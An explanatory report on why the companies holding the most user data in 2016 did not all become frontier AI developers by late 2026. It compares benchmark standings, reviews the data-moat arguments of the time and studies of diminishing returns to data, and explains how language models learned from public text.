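# Why the data-rich companies expected to lead AI in 2016 did not all lead in frontier models

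## Who was expected to lead in 2016, and who leads in December 2026

In the mid-2010s, many researchers, executives and investors expected the companies with the most user data to lead artificial intelligence (AI). Google had people's searches, Facebook had their photographs and friendships, and Amazon had their purchases. Newcomers had no comparable data. In December 2026, the three strongest models on the market come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not exist in 2016, and OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory in its first year, with no consumer product. Facebook, now Meta, came close to the top in October 2026. Most of the other favourites trail, though several earn a great deal from AI that others trained.

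### How a model learns, and from what

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, puts Amazon's newest model at 1.1 trillion parameters. To train a model, a computer runs an example through the function, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next example.

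In supervised learning, people supply the right answers that a model learns from. Engineers who want a model to recognize faces, for example, show it photographs labelled with names. Hired workers can add these labels, but ordinary users also label examples without meaning to when they tag a friend in a photograph, or click the third search result and skip the first two.

The leading models of 2026 instead start with pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which a language model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the word that comes next. In post-training, developers then shape the model with human feedback, demonstrations and tasks that a computer can check. The computing work this takes is called compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition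 or multiplication, and OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ of them in 2020.

User data means the records a company holds because people use its products, such as clicks, searches, purchases, posts, photographs, private messages and voice recordings. Public text means text that anyone with a web crawler or a library can collect. A comment on an open forum is public text even though a user typed it. Conversations with ChatGPT are user data, and OpenAI now has a vast store of them. But it began collecting them only in November 2022, so they can hardly explain how OpenAI got far enough to launch ChatGPT.

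### The test group

A fair test needs a list of favourites drawn up before the results were known. Most of the list used here comes from the founding companies of the Partnership on AI, an industry body for good practice in the field. Google DeepMind (2016) announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016 together with IBM, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. Apple joined in January 2017, and the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists it among the six founding companies. All six are American, so the list also includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the dominant Chinese internet companies of the day. In this report, these nine companies are the presumed leaders, and any developer outside the group is an entrant.

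The futurist Amy Webb named the same nine companies in her book *The Big Nine* (2019), more than three years before ChatGPT. Her choice gives the list some support. The Partnership's purpose was good practice, so its membership is only indirect evidence of who people expected to win. IBM is an odd inclusion, because it sells mostly to other businesses and held fewer records about ordinary people than the rest. ByteDance is missing because Douyin, the Chinese original of its app TikTok, had only just appeared in September 2016, and adding the company now would mean using hindsight.

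DeepMind is hard to classify. The London laboratory had little user data of its own, but Google, which bought it in 2014, had more than almost anyone. The 2016 announcement lists "DeepMind/Google" as a single member, and Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group in 2023, so it makes sense to count the two as one company. Google's success is then weaker evidence for the value of user data, because some of that success may come from a laboratory that never depended on such data.

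### What counts as leading

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or close to the best publicly available capability on a given date, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains such models itself. A company can also profit greatly from a frontier model it didn't train. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and rents computing power to it; Herrera describes hosting companies like Anthropic as Amazon's main value to the industry for most of the ChatGPT era. Apple agreed in January 2026 to build its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. If owning shares counted, Microsoft would have been a leader for years because of OpenAI's work, but the 2016 expectation was about who would be able to make the best AI.

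This section measures "close to the best" with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers. The fifth version, released on 27 October, is a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the coding test with the most weight, a model has to change real open-source software, and graders judge whether the maintainers would accept the change. Sixty percent of the index is based on private test sets or held-out answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for the tests.

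The most heavily weighted office-work test produces an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players get from their wins and losses. Google's Neon has a rating of 1,700, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.60. The test carries 15 percent of the total weight, so it contributes 9 of Neon's 61 points.

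A developer counts as a frontier developer in late November 2026 if a general-purpose model that it trained itself scores within ten points of the top of this index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship gained five points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months apart, so ten points is roughly two such upgrades.

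The index consists mainly of English text, which could underrate companies whose customers mostly write Chinese. Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. Its headline rankings also use each model's highest-scoring effort setting, regardless of cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tops the index at $26.54 per task, about four times what Neon costs, so a buyer who weighs cost might well rank Neon higher.

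### Standings in late 2026

Who leads depends on the date. In September 2026, under the index's previous version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 53 each. Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 41. Counting every company within ten points of the top as a leader would have included Meta and excluded Google. On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with GPT-6 Astra and returned Google to the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

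Four weeks later the tests changed. Under the fifth version, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57, though the two had just tied. A day later, Google's next model took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and within three weeks Google was third again. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning author who republishes the scores, stores the date of each data pull because a difference in scores may reflect the tests as much as the models.

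Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led in November, but rankings differed on which came first. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's model first at 65, ahead of OpenAI's at 62 and Google's at 61. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though it calls the model bad at software engineering. It describes Neon as an impressive improvement but still overrated.

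Meta is the hardest of the presumed leaders to classify. It launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, and Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that they matched or beat its rivals' latest models on Meta's own benchmarks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed them behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Argon. Meta ranked a little lower on the new index. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with a leading score of 58, and Argon came next at 50, so Meta had 50 or lower. Meta may have been within ten points of the leader that day, but it no longer was after Fable 5.2 arrived.

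Alibaba's position is the least certain. Its Qwen4 Max came out in November and ranks seventh in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a test of office tasks across 44 occupations in which Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranks second. The test is a poor guide to overall ability. No OpenAI model is in its top fifteen, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ties with Google's Carbon, although they score 32 and 60 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from the index in October. Alibaba's previous large model, Qwen3.8, was 13 points behind the leader on the index in September.

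Amazon's own figures show that it does not lead in frontier models. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and tested it on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo solved 65 percent of them, against 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81 percent for GPT-6 Astra, two September models that their makers had already surpassed. Ergo beats both on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks, it scores 21, against 68 for GPT-6 Astra. Ergo also trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, a Chinese startup founded in 2023, on both benchmarks, although it beats Kimi on Amazon's private tasks. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) noted that an outside ranking of agent skills put Ergo 32nd overall. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but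 it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

Microsoft also trains its own models and promotes their low price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 has 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. This is Microsoft's own comparison and covers only coding, so it does not qualify Microsoft as a frontier developer under a definition that requires general ability.

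The evidence is thinner for the remaining companies. By default, Artificial Analysis shows 27 of the 734 models it has tested, including models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent but none from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Apple or Baidu. Artificial Analysis chooses which models to show, so a company's absence is only a hint about its standing, though it would be strange to leave out a model near the top.

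| Developer | Best own model | Standing | Within ten points of the top? | Source and date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Presumed leaders** | | | | |
| Google (with DeepMind) | Gemini 4 Neon | 61, third | Yes | Artificial Analysis, 18 Nov. |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or lower | No | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct. |
| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max | Seventh on a separate office-work test | Uncertain | Artificial Analysis, Nov. |
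| Tencent | Hunyuan family | Outside the top six | No | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct. |
| Amazon | Ergo | 32nd on a separate agent ranking | No | EconoTimes, 4 Dec. |
| Microsoft | MAI family | Not in the default selection | Very unlikely | Artificial Analysis, Nov. |
| Baidu | Ernie family | Not in the default selection | Very unlikely | Artificial Analysis, Nov. |
| IBM | Granite family | Not in the default selection | Very unlikely | Artificial Analysis, Nov. |
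| Apple | Apple Foundation Models | Not in the default selection | Very unlikely | Artificial Analysis, Nov. |
| **Entrants** | | | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65, first | Yes | Artificial Analysis, Nov. |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62, second | Yes | Artificial Analysis, 17 Nov. |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | Outside the top six | No | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct. |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | No | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct. |
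| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | No | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct. |

A ten-point cut-off gives the same three frontier developers as any other cut-off from five to about twelve points, because Google is four points behind the leader and Meta is about fourteen or more behind. Qwen4 Max would be an exception if its score falls between Google's and Meta's.

### The question

One of the nine presumed leaders is a frontier developer. That is a far higher success rate than startups have had, since a great many set out to build general-purpose models and two are at the top. Meta also came close, and Alibaba may be close now, so being a data-rich company in 2016 was plainly no handicap.

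Google's place at the top also doesn't show that its data put it there. The companies with the most user data also had money, data centres and engineers, and any of those could explain Google's position. The 2016 expectation was more specific than "big technology companies will do well", so it can be tested. It implied that developers with a great deal of user data would beat developers with almost none, and that competitors would struggle to make up for lacking such data. The success of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not among the data-rich companies, contradicts it. Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Tencent all had a great deal of data about very many people, but their models now range from third in the world to nowhere near the top.

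The question is why the user data that companies held in 2016 was such a poor predictor of which companies would lead in 2026, whether we compare the nine expected leaders with each other or with the entrants that started with no user data.

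## The argument that user data would decide AI leadership

In 2016, the case for the data-rich companies was scattered across op-eds, business articles and talks, often in no more than a sentence or two. Pieced together, it has five premises:

1. Data limits the performance of AI systems more than algorithms do.
2. The data that matters is user data.
3. Rivals can neither get that data nor replace it with something else.
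4. The companies that hold the data can train on it, and will.
5. A feedback loop widens their lead: more users give more data, which makes a better product, which attracts more users.

The conclusion is that the companies with the most user data will lead AI.

The argument weakens if any of its premises fails. Holding data matters less if a better algorithm improves results more than a bigger dataset does. Entrants don't need Google's or Facebook's data if they can find other data that works as well. A company gains nothing from records it cannot or does not use. Without the feedback loop, the data-rich companies could still lead, but only until someone else had collected enough data.

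### Who made the argument

Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research team and in 2016 ran Baidu's AI group of about 1,200 people, gave the clearest version of this argument. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) told executives that nearly all of AI's recent progress had come from supervised learning, which needs a huge number of labelled examples. A photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recognizer needs tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. Software was much easier to get, because researchers published their methods and often their code. Ng wrote that a leading team could copy another's software within a year or two, but that getting another company's data was extremely hard. He concluded that data was "the defensible barrier for many businesses".

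That is a narrower claim than the one about AI leadership. Ng was advising executives on how to use AI in their own companies, and saw no clear path yet to higher levels of machine intelligence. Ng also called talent a scarce resource, because somebody has to adapt the free software to a company's own data. In Ng's view, then, a company with rich data and weak researchers wouldn't get far. Still, *AI Transformation Playbook* (Ng, 2018) listed Google, Baidu, Microsoft and Facebook as companies in which AI had already created tremendous value, and all four were presumed leaders.

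Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, applied similar reasoning to OpenAI within days of its launch in December 2015. In The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, Lawrence (2015) compared an algorithm to a recipe and data to the ingredients. Lawrence argued that Google and Facebook could give their recipes away because the companies' real value lay in what they knew about their users. OpenAI was hiring excellent researchers, but Lawrence asked how it would get enough data. Lawrence also wrote that a lack of large computing facilities had held the field back, though most of the piece is about data.

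Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, extended the argument to countries. Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AI had moved from an age of discovery, in which a few elite researchers mattered most, to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers with a lot of data would win. China had more internet users than any other country, and because they paid for meals, taxis and shared bicycles by phone, there were records of what they did offline as well as online. Lee named seven giants of the AI age, all of them presumed leaders: Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Lee allowed that another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most of the progress of the 2010s, could change who led, but thought such breakthroughs rare.

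According to The Waiter's Pad's *andrew ng* (2018), a blogger's notes on a talk, Ng also told Stanford students that data leads to a product, the product brings users, and the users generate more data, until the company has a business it can defend. Web search is the standard example of this feedback loop. A search engine improves its ranking by recording which results people click. A new engine has few users and so collects few clicks, which means it ranks results less well and struggles to attract users.

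Business writers passed the idea on to managers. In *The Machine Learning Race Is Really a Data Race*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Beck and Libert argued that off-the-shelf tools had turned algorithms into a commodity, and that a company would gain nothing by studying the same data as its competitors.

The premise that companies could and would train on the data they held got much less attention. It probably seemed obvious, since Google, Facebook and Amazon were already using clicks and purchases to rank results, target adverts and recommend products. Privacy law and the companies' own promises later made it less obvious.

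### Why it seemed reasonable

Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that simple methods with an enormous amount of data often beat elaborate methods with less. This is good support for the premise that data matters more than algorithms, but it gives little support to the importance of user data. They recommended learning from the noisy, unlabelled data that people produce in ordinary tasks, because there is so much more of it than labelled data. Their main example was a trillion-word collection that Google had gathered from public web pages and released to other researchers in 2006. Learning from unlabelled text in this way is closer to how developers pretrain language models in 2026 than to Ng's account of supervised learning.

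The strongest experimental evidence was *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017), which reported the results of training computer-vision models on 300 million pictures. Researchers had used faster chips and larger models every year since about 2012, but they still mostly trained on ImageNet, a public set of about a million labelled pictures. The 300 million pictures came from JFT-300M, an internal Google collection derived from the data behind its image search. An algorithm had sorted them into 18,291 categories using signals from web pages, links between pages and feedback from users. About 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

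They trained a network on these pictures and then adapted it to other tasks, including object detection, in which a model draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. On the COCO benchmark, a network first trained on ImageNet scored 34.3, one first trained on Google's collection scored 36.7, and one first trained on both scored 37.4. On another benchmark, PASCAL VOC, the score rose from 76.3 with ImageNet to 81.4 with Google's collection. The researchers also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so going from 10 million to 100 million adds about as many points as going from 100 million to a billion would.

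More data helped, even when a fifth of the labels were wrong. But the pictures came from all over the web, and the only user data was the feedback that helped to label them. A competitor could have crawled the pictures but not obtained the feedback. Sun and colleagues thought this feedback might partly explain why their results kept improving when those of an earlier study of 100 million Flickr photographs had levelled off, but they thought the earlier study's smaller networks mattered more.

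The Google researchers' experiments also show how much computing it took to benefit from so many pictures. On object detection, a 152-layer network gained about 3 points from the larger collection, while a 50-layer network gained 1.87. The full training schedule was about ten passes through the data, but the researchers stopped after four for lack of time, and even those took two months on 50 graphics chips.

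Facebook's collection of Instagram pictures, which users had labelled with hashtags, was much more clearly user data. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of this work, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) trained on these pictures and also found logarithmic gains. This is good evidence that user data could improve an AI system and that a company holding it would use it. The survey also reports that model size seemed to limit performance in all of these studies.

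### Diminishing returns

Suppose that a model's error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of training examples. Each tenfold increase in examples then cuts the error by about 21 percent, so a hundred times the data cuts it by 37 percent. To halve the error, a company needs about a thousand times the data.

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, where Ng had led the AI group, measured how steep such curves are. For each of several tasks, they cut a standard training set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. They looked for the best model at each size and recorded its error on examples outside the training set. For German-to-English translation, they used a public set of 4.5 million sentence pairs. In every field they tested, the error followed a power law (a constant multiplied by the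 number of training examples raised to a fixed exponent). The exponents in real applications usually fell between −0.07 and −0.35, while earlier theory had predicted steeper exponents of −0.5 or −1. This was an early scaling law, a measured formula for how a model's error falls as model size, data or compute grows.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
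|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07 | Flattest typical curve in Hestness and colleagues | 15% | about 20,000 times |
| −0.10 | The illustration above | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| −0.128 | German–English translation in Hestness and colleagues | 26% | about 225 times |
| −0.35 | Steepest typical curve in Hestness and colleagues | 55% | about 7 times |
| −0.50 | Earlier theory | 68% | 4 times |

These curves weaken the argument that the volume of data alone decides who leads. With an exponent of −0.1, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data makes about 26 percent more errors. If the leader gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, the rival gets 6.3 wrong. Few people would notice that difference in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it could matter a great deal in a self-driving car. The improvement from more data also stops eventually, because some errors remain however much data a model has.

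A flat curve also makes better algorithms more valuable relative to data. With the same exponent, an algorithm that cuts errors by 21 percent helps as much as having ten times the data. Hestness and colleagues found that better model designs lowered the whole curve without changing its steepness, so a better design helps a small company as well as a large one.

Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, made a similar point with the results of the annual ImageNet competition. The winning error rate had fallen for several years although the number of training pictures stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from factors such as algorithms, hardware and expertise. Hal Varian was Google's chief economist, and Google had an interest in persuading regulators that data was no great barrier to competitors, but anyone can check the ImageNet results.

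Ng had already given the best reply to this in 2016. He argued that algorithms may matter a great deal, but if everyone can copy them within two years, they give nobody a lasting lead, and data becomes the main difference between companies. That holds as long as researchers keep publishing, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training compute.

### Scarce for everyone, or only for rivals

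People who argued about data often treated three claims as one: that data helps, that it is scarce, and that only rivals lack it. Labelled scans of a rare cancer would greatly help a developer of medical AI, but they are scarce for everyone, including Google. Public text also helps, and hardly anyone is short of it. Facebook has a record of who is friends with whom that its competitors don't have. Data can give its holder a lead only if competitors lack it and it helps with the task in question.

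The experiments on pictures and translation measure how much a model improves with more examples, not whether a competitor could find comparable examples elsewhere. Ng's remark that it is hard to get someone else's data also leaves this question open, because a startup that cannot obtain Google's search logs may not need them if it can train on something else.

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2018) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that data isn't used up, so any number of firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once. If rivals lack a dataset that one firm holds, it is because that firm withholds it or the law stops the firm from sharing it.

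Varian also listed ways to get data without already having users: scraping the web, paying people to label examples, buying or sharing datasets, using government records, and generating examples by computer. When Google began working on speech recognition, it had neither expertise nor data, so it hired experts, who set up a telephone directory that people could speak to. A caller asked for a pizzeria by name, the system offered a number, and Google learned from what the caller did next. Millions of such calls trained the system. Google's example shows that a company can create the data it needs, though a small startup would have found it harder to run a free telephone directory for millions of people.

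Judith Chevalier, a Yale economist who commented on Varian's chapter, agreed that data probably has diminishing returns like other resources. But she could imagine cases in which exclusive ownership of data gives an established company an almost insurmountable advantage. Both can be true, because more data adds little for a company that already has plenty, while a newcomer may have none.

Competition authorities still have to weigh whether user data decides AI leadership. Truth on the Market's commentary *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) argues that generative AI should not be regulated on the theory that a few companies will monopolize data. It is advocacy, but the success of Anthropic and OpenAI supports its argument.

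### Early tests on real companies

Removing some of a company's user data is a good way to test whether having a lot of it gives the company an advantage. Something close to this happened after European regulators pressed search engines in 2008 to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Microsoft's Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Google did not change its policy in this period.

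Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used these changes as a natural experiment. They reasoned that people who get poor results search again, on the same engine or another, so shorter logs should lead to more repeat searches if they make results worse. Using UK browsing data, they measured how much of the traffic leaving each search engine went to a search site, and compared the engine that had changed its policy with those that hadn't. The difference was small and statistically insignificant for both Bing and Yahoo. It was also insignificant when Yahoo went back to storing logs for 18 months in 2011.

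This is weaker evidence against the value of user data than it first appears. For Bing, the estimate over the shortest period is fairly precise and is consistent with a rise in repeat searches of at most about 3 percent of the average. The six-month estimate is much less precise, and a rise of about a quarter would fit the data. The policies were also meant mainly to make the logs anonymous. Microsoft said it would delete the IP address attached to each query, but it may have kept the query itself. Both engines were also much smaller than Google. Yahoo later reversed its policy, saying it needed more data to keep up with its competitors.

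Chiou and Tucker suggested that old logs may help little because so many queries are new. Google had reported that 20 percent of each day's searches had not appeared in the previous 90 days. Ng draws the opposite conclusion, that a search engine keeps improving for a long time as it collects more clicks, because rare queries make up a large share of all searches. Which conclusion holds depends on how rare the queries are. A longer log or more users will help with a question people ask once a year, but no log contains a question that nobody has asked before. Chiou and Tucker's study doesn't refute Ng, because they tested the effect of how long an engine keeps its logs, and Ng's claim is mostly about how many users it has.

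*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2018), by Patrick Bajari, then Amazon's chief economist, and colleagues, tested whether more data improved Amazon's forecasts of how much of each product it would sell. A longer sales history for a product improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but having more products in the same category mostly made no difference. Forecasts also improved over the years even after the researchers had allowed for both kinds of data, and they attributed this improvement to better models and technology.

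This suggests that Amazon's large catalogue did little to help it predict sales of any one item. But the study didn't compare Amazon with smaller shops, and Amazon may still forecast better than they do because it has more customers for each product, which makes its sales figures less noisy.

### When a feedback loop protects a company

The feedback loop was the least tested part of the argument. Lawyers and regulators had begun to call it a "data network effect", by analogy with a telephone network, which becomes more valuable as more people join. Varian thought the name was wrong because a telephone network gains value more or less automatically, while a company has to invest in collecting data and hire people who can learn from it. He called this learning by doing, like a factory that gets cheaper to run as its workers gain experience. He saw skills as the usual bottleneck, which would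 mean that a large store of user data could go unused for years.

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019), Martin Casado and Peter Lauten, venture capitalists at Andreessen Horowitz, went further and argued that the loop tends to slow down as a company collects more data. New data costs more to find, because the company collects the easy examples first, and it adds less, because it overlaps with what the company already has. Their main evidence is a study of customer-service chatbots. The first examples covered common questions, such as where a package is, but many questions came up only once, in odd wording. Once the examples covered about 40 percent of what customers asked, adding more made no difference.

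The 40 percent ceiling was due as much to the chatbots of 2019 as to the limits of data. A modern language model can understand a question phrased in a way it has never seen, because it learned the language from other text. A better kind of model raised the ceiling in customer service when more customer questions could not. Casado and Lauten knew of a startup with a handful of engineers that generated artificial data and beat two huge companies with decades of records. They didn't name it, so the story is hard to check. They also accepted that data protects some businesses, such as credit bureaus, whose sources are hard for others to reach.

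*Data is not the new oil* (2018), written by investors, described a problem for startups that hoped to build a loop of their own. If a product needs a lot of data before it is any good, the startup can't attract the users who would supply the data. If it needs only a little, competitors can soon collect the same amount. By this reasoning, the loop favours companies that already have users, which is one reason people expected the presumed leaders to stay ahead.

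The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright modelled this competition in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). In their model, two companies sell rival products, and each product improves as its maker learns from customers' data. Winning a customer today makes a company's product better tomorrow, so each company has a reason to charge less now. The outcome depends on how much data each company starts with and on the shape of the learning curve. If a product stops improving after its first million customers, a company with a hundred million customers has no advantage in quality over one with two million. If the product keeps improving as it gains customers, the larger company keeps its advantage.

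Hagiu and Wright also distinguish between learning across users and learning about one user. Search engines learn across users: one person's clicks improve results for everybody, which makes the search engine more attractive to new users. A music app that learns one listener's taste gives that listener a reason to stay, but it doesn't get better for anyone else. A feedback loop that lets one company pull ahead of the whole market needs learning across users.

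Ng later became more cautious about data as a barrier. In the letter *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, he wrote that data protects a company well when performance keeps improving over the range of data that competitors can realistically collect, as in web search, or when the right answers keep changing, as on social media. The protection is weak if performance levels off or the right answers stay the same for years. In speech recognition, for example, the same sounds keep meaning the same words, so competitors have time to catch up.

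By these criteria, a social network is easier to defend against competitors than a general-purpose language model. Users' interests change every day, and only the company that runs the network can record what they choose to look at. Much of what a language model has to learn, such as grammar, arithmetic and Python, changes slowly, and anyone with a web crawler can collect examples of it.

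## Why public text took the place of user data

By 2016, the non-profit Common Crawl had spent several years copying large parts of the web and giving the copies away. But supervised learning needs labelled examples, and nobody had labelled these pages, so they looked much less valuable than Google's record of which search results people chose. This made it plausible to argue, as people did in 2016, that the data that matters is user data and that rivals can neither get it nor replace it. Both premises became much less convincing for language models once researchers found how much a model could learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text.

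### How text supplies its own answers

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. In practice it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 words each in English. Cutting a sentence after any word makes a training example, in which the model predicts the next word from the words before the cut.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted:

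L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the word at position i, p is the probability the model gave that word after seeing the words before it, ln is the natural logarithm, and N is the number of predictions. The loss on a word is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and rises steeply as the probability falls towards 0. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used this objective to pretrain GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*.

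In this example, each word in the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees" is one token. The probabilities below are invented, but the losses are calculated from them.

| Words so far | Right answer | Probability before update | Loss | Probability after update | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | boils | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| Water boils | at | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Water boils at | 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
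| Water boils at 100 | degrees | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| **Average loss** | | | **1.44** | | **1.25** |

One update to the model's parameters makes the right words a little more probable. Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example, perplexity falls from 4.2 to 3.5. The starting value of 4.2 means the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing between 4.2 equally likely words.

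A language model that learns by predicting the next word gets four training examples from the five words "Water boils at 100 degrees." Some of them teach grammar, but a model can't give "100" a high probability without having learned something about water.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explained why learning to predict text could replace labelled data for many tasks. A translation example can be written as an English sentence followed by its French translation. A supervised translation system learns to predict only the French, while a language model learns to predict the whole text, so a model that predicted all text perfectly would also translate perfectly. The web contains many accidental examples, such as a quotation from someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and says the French "parfum" sounds better.

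Their model, GPT-2, matched or beat three of four comparison systems on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, without using the test's 127,000 training examples. That was promising but not yet very useful. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-2 was still more than 35 points behind the best system on CoQA and got only 4 percent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

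OpenAI's GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, it correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test. The best specialized system scored 68.0 percent, although it had trained on the task and could look things up. On Natural Questions, another question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent and the specialized system 44.5 percent. Training on labelled examples still helped in 2020, but a company could build a capable model without a large set of them.

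### Why clicks and purchases don't fit

A search log might record that somebody typed "cheap flights Lisbon", saw ten results and clicked the third. A purchase record has a customer number, a product, a price and a time. Engineers can apply the same formula to such records, because they form sequences in which the next item can be predicted. The resulting model would predict what people will click or buy next, which is worth a great deal to a shop or an advertising company.

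A model trained on user records learns little beyond predicting behavior such as clicks and purchases, because the records contain little else. Manuals and recipe blogs explain how a pressure cooker works, which a model can't learn from a record that a customer bought one. Books, web pages and computer code contain explanations, arguments, worked examples and corrections, and a model has to imitate all of these to predict the text well.

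Posts, emails and private messages are text, so they fit the training objective as well as web pages do, and Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Tencent held enormous amounts of them. Whether this gave those companies an advantage depends on whether private text teaches a model something that public text doesn't. Radford and colleagues, who developed GPT-2, considered learning mainly from dialogue but worried that this was too restrictive when the internet held so much information that was "passively available without the need for interactive communication".

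### What OpenAI trained on

OpenAI pretrained GPT-1 on BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers chose it over a news collection of about the same size because they wanted long stretches of continuous text, and the news sentences were in random order. After some further training on labelled examples for each task, GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tasks.

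For GPT-2, OpenAI first tried Common Crawl but found that many of its pages were unintelligible. It then collected pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on each other's posts, and kept those whose posts had a score of at least three. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. The votes showed which pages people found worthwhile, as clicks do for a search engine. Because Reddit's votes were public, OpenAI could use the judgement of millions of people without having its own users.

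Brown and colleagues published the full mixture for GPT-3:

| Source | Share of training | Times the model read it | Size (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pages from Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, kept the pages that resembled high-quality collections, removed near-duplicates, and ended up with 570 gigabytes. It also sampled some sources more often than others. WebText2, a larger version of WebText, made up less than 4 percent of the collected text but 22 percent of the training mix. OpenAI had more text than it used, because training ended before going through all of the filtered Common Crawl text.

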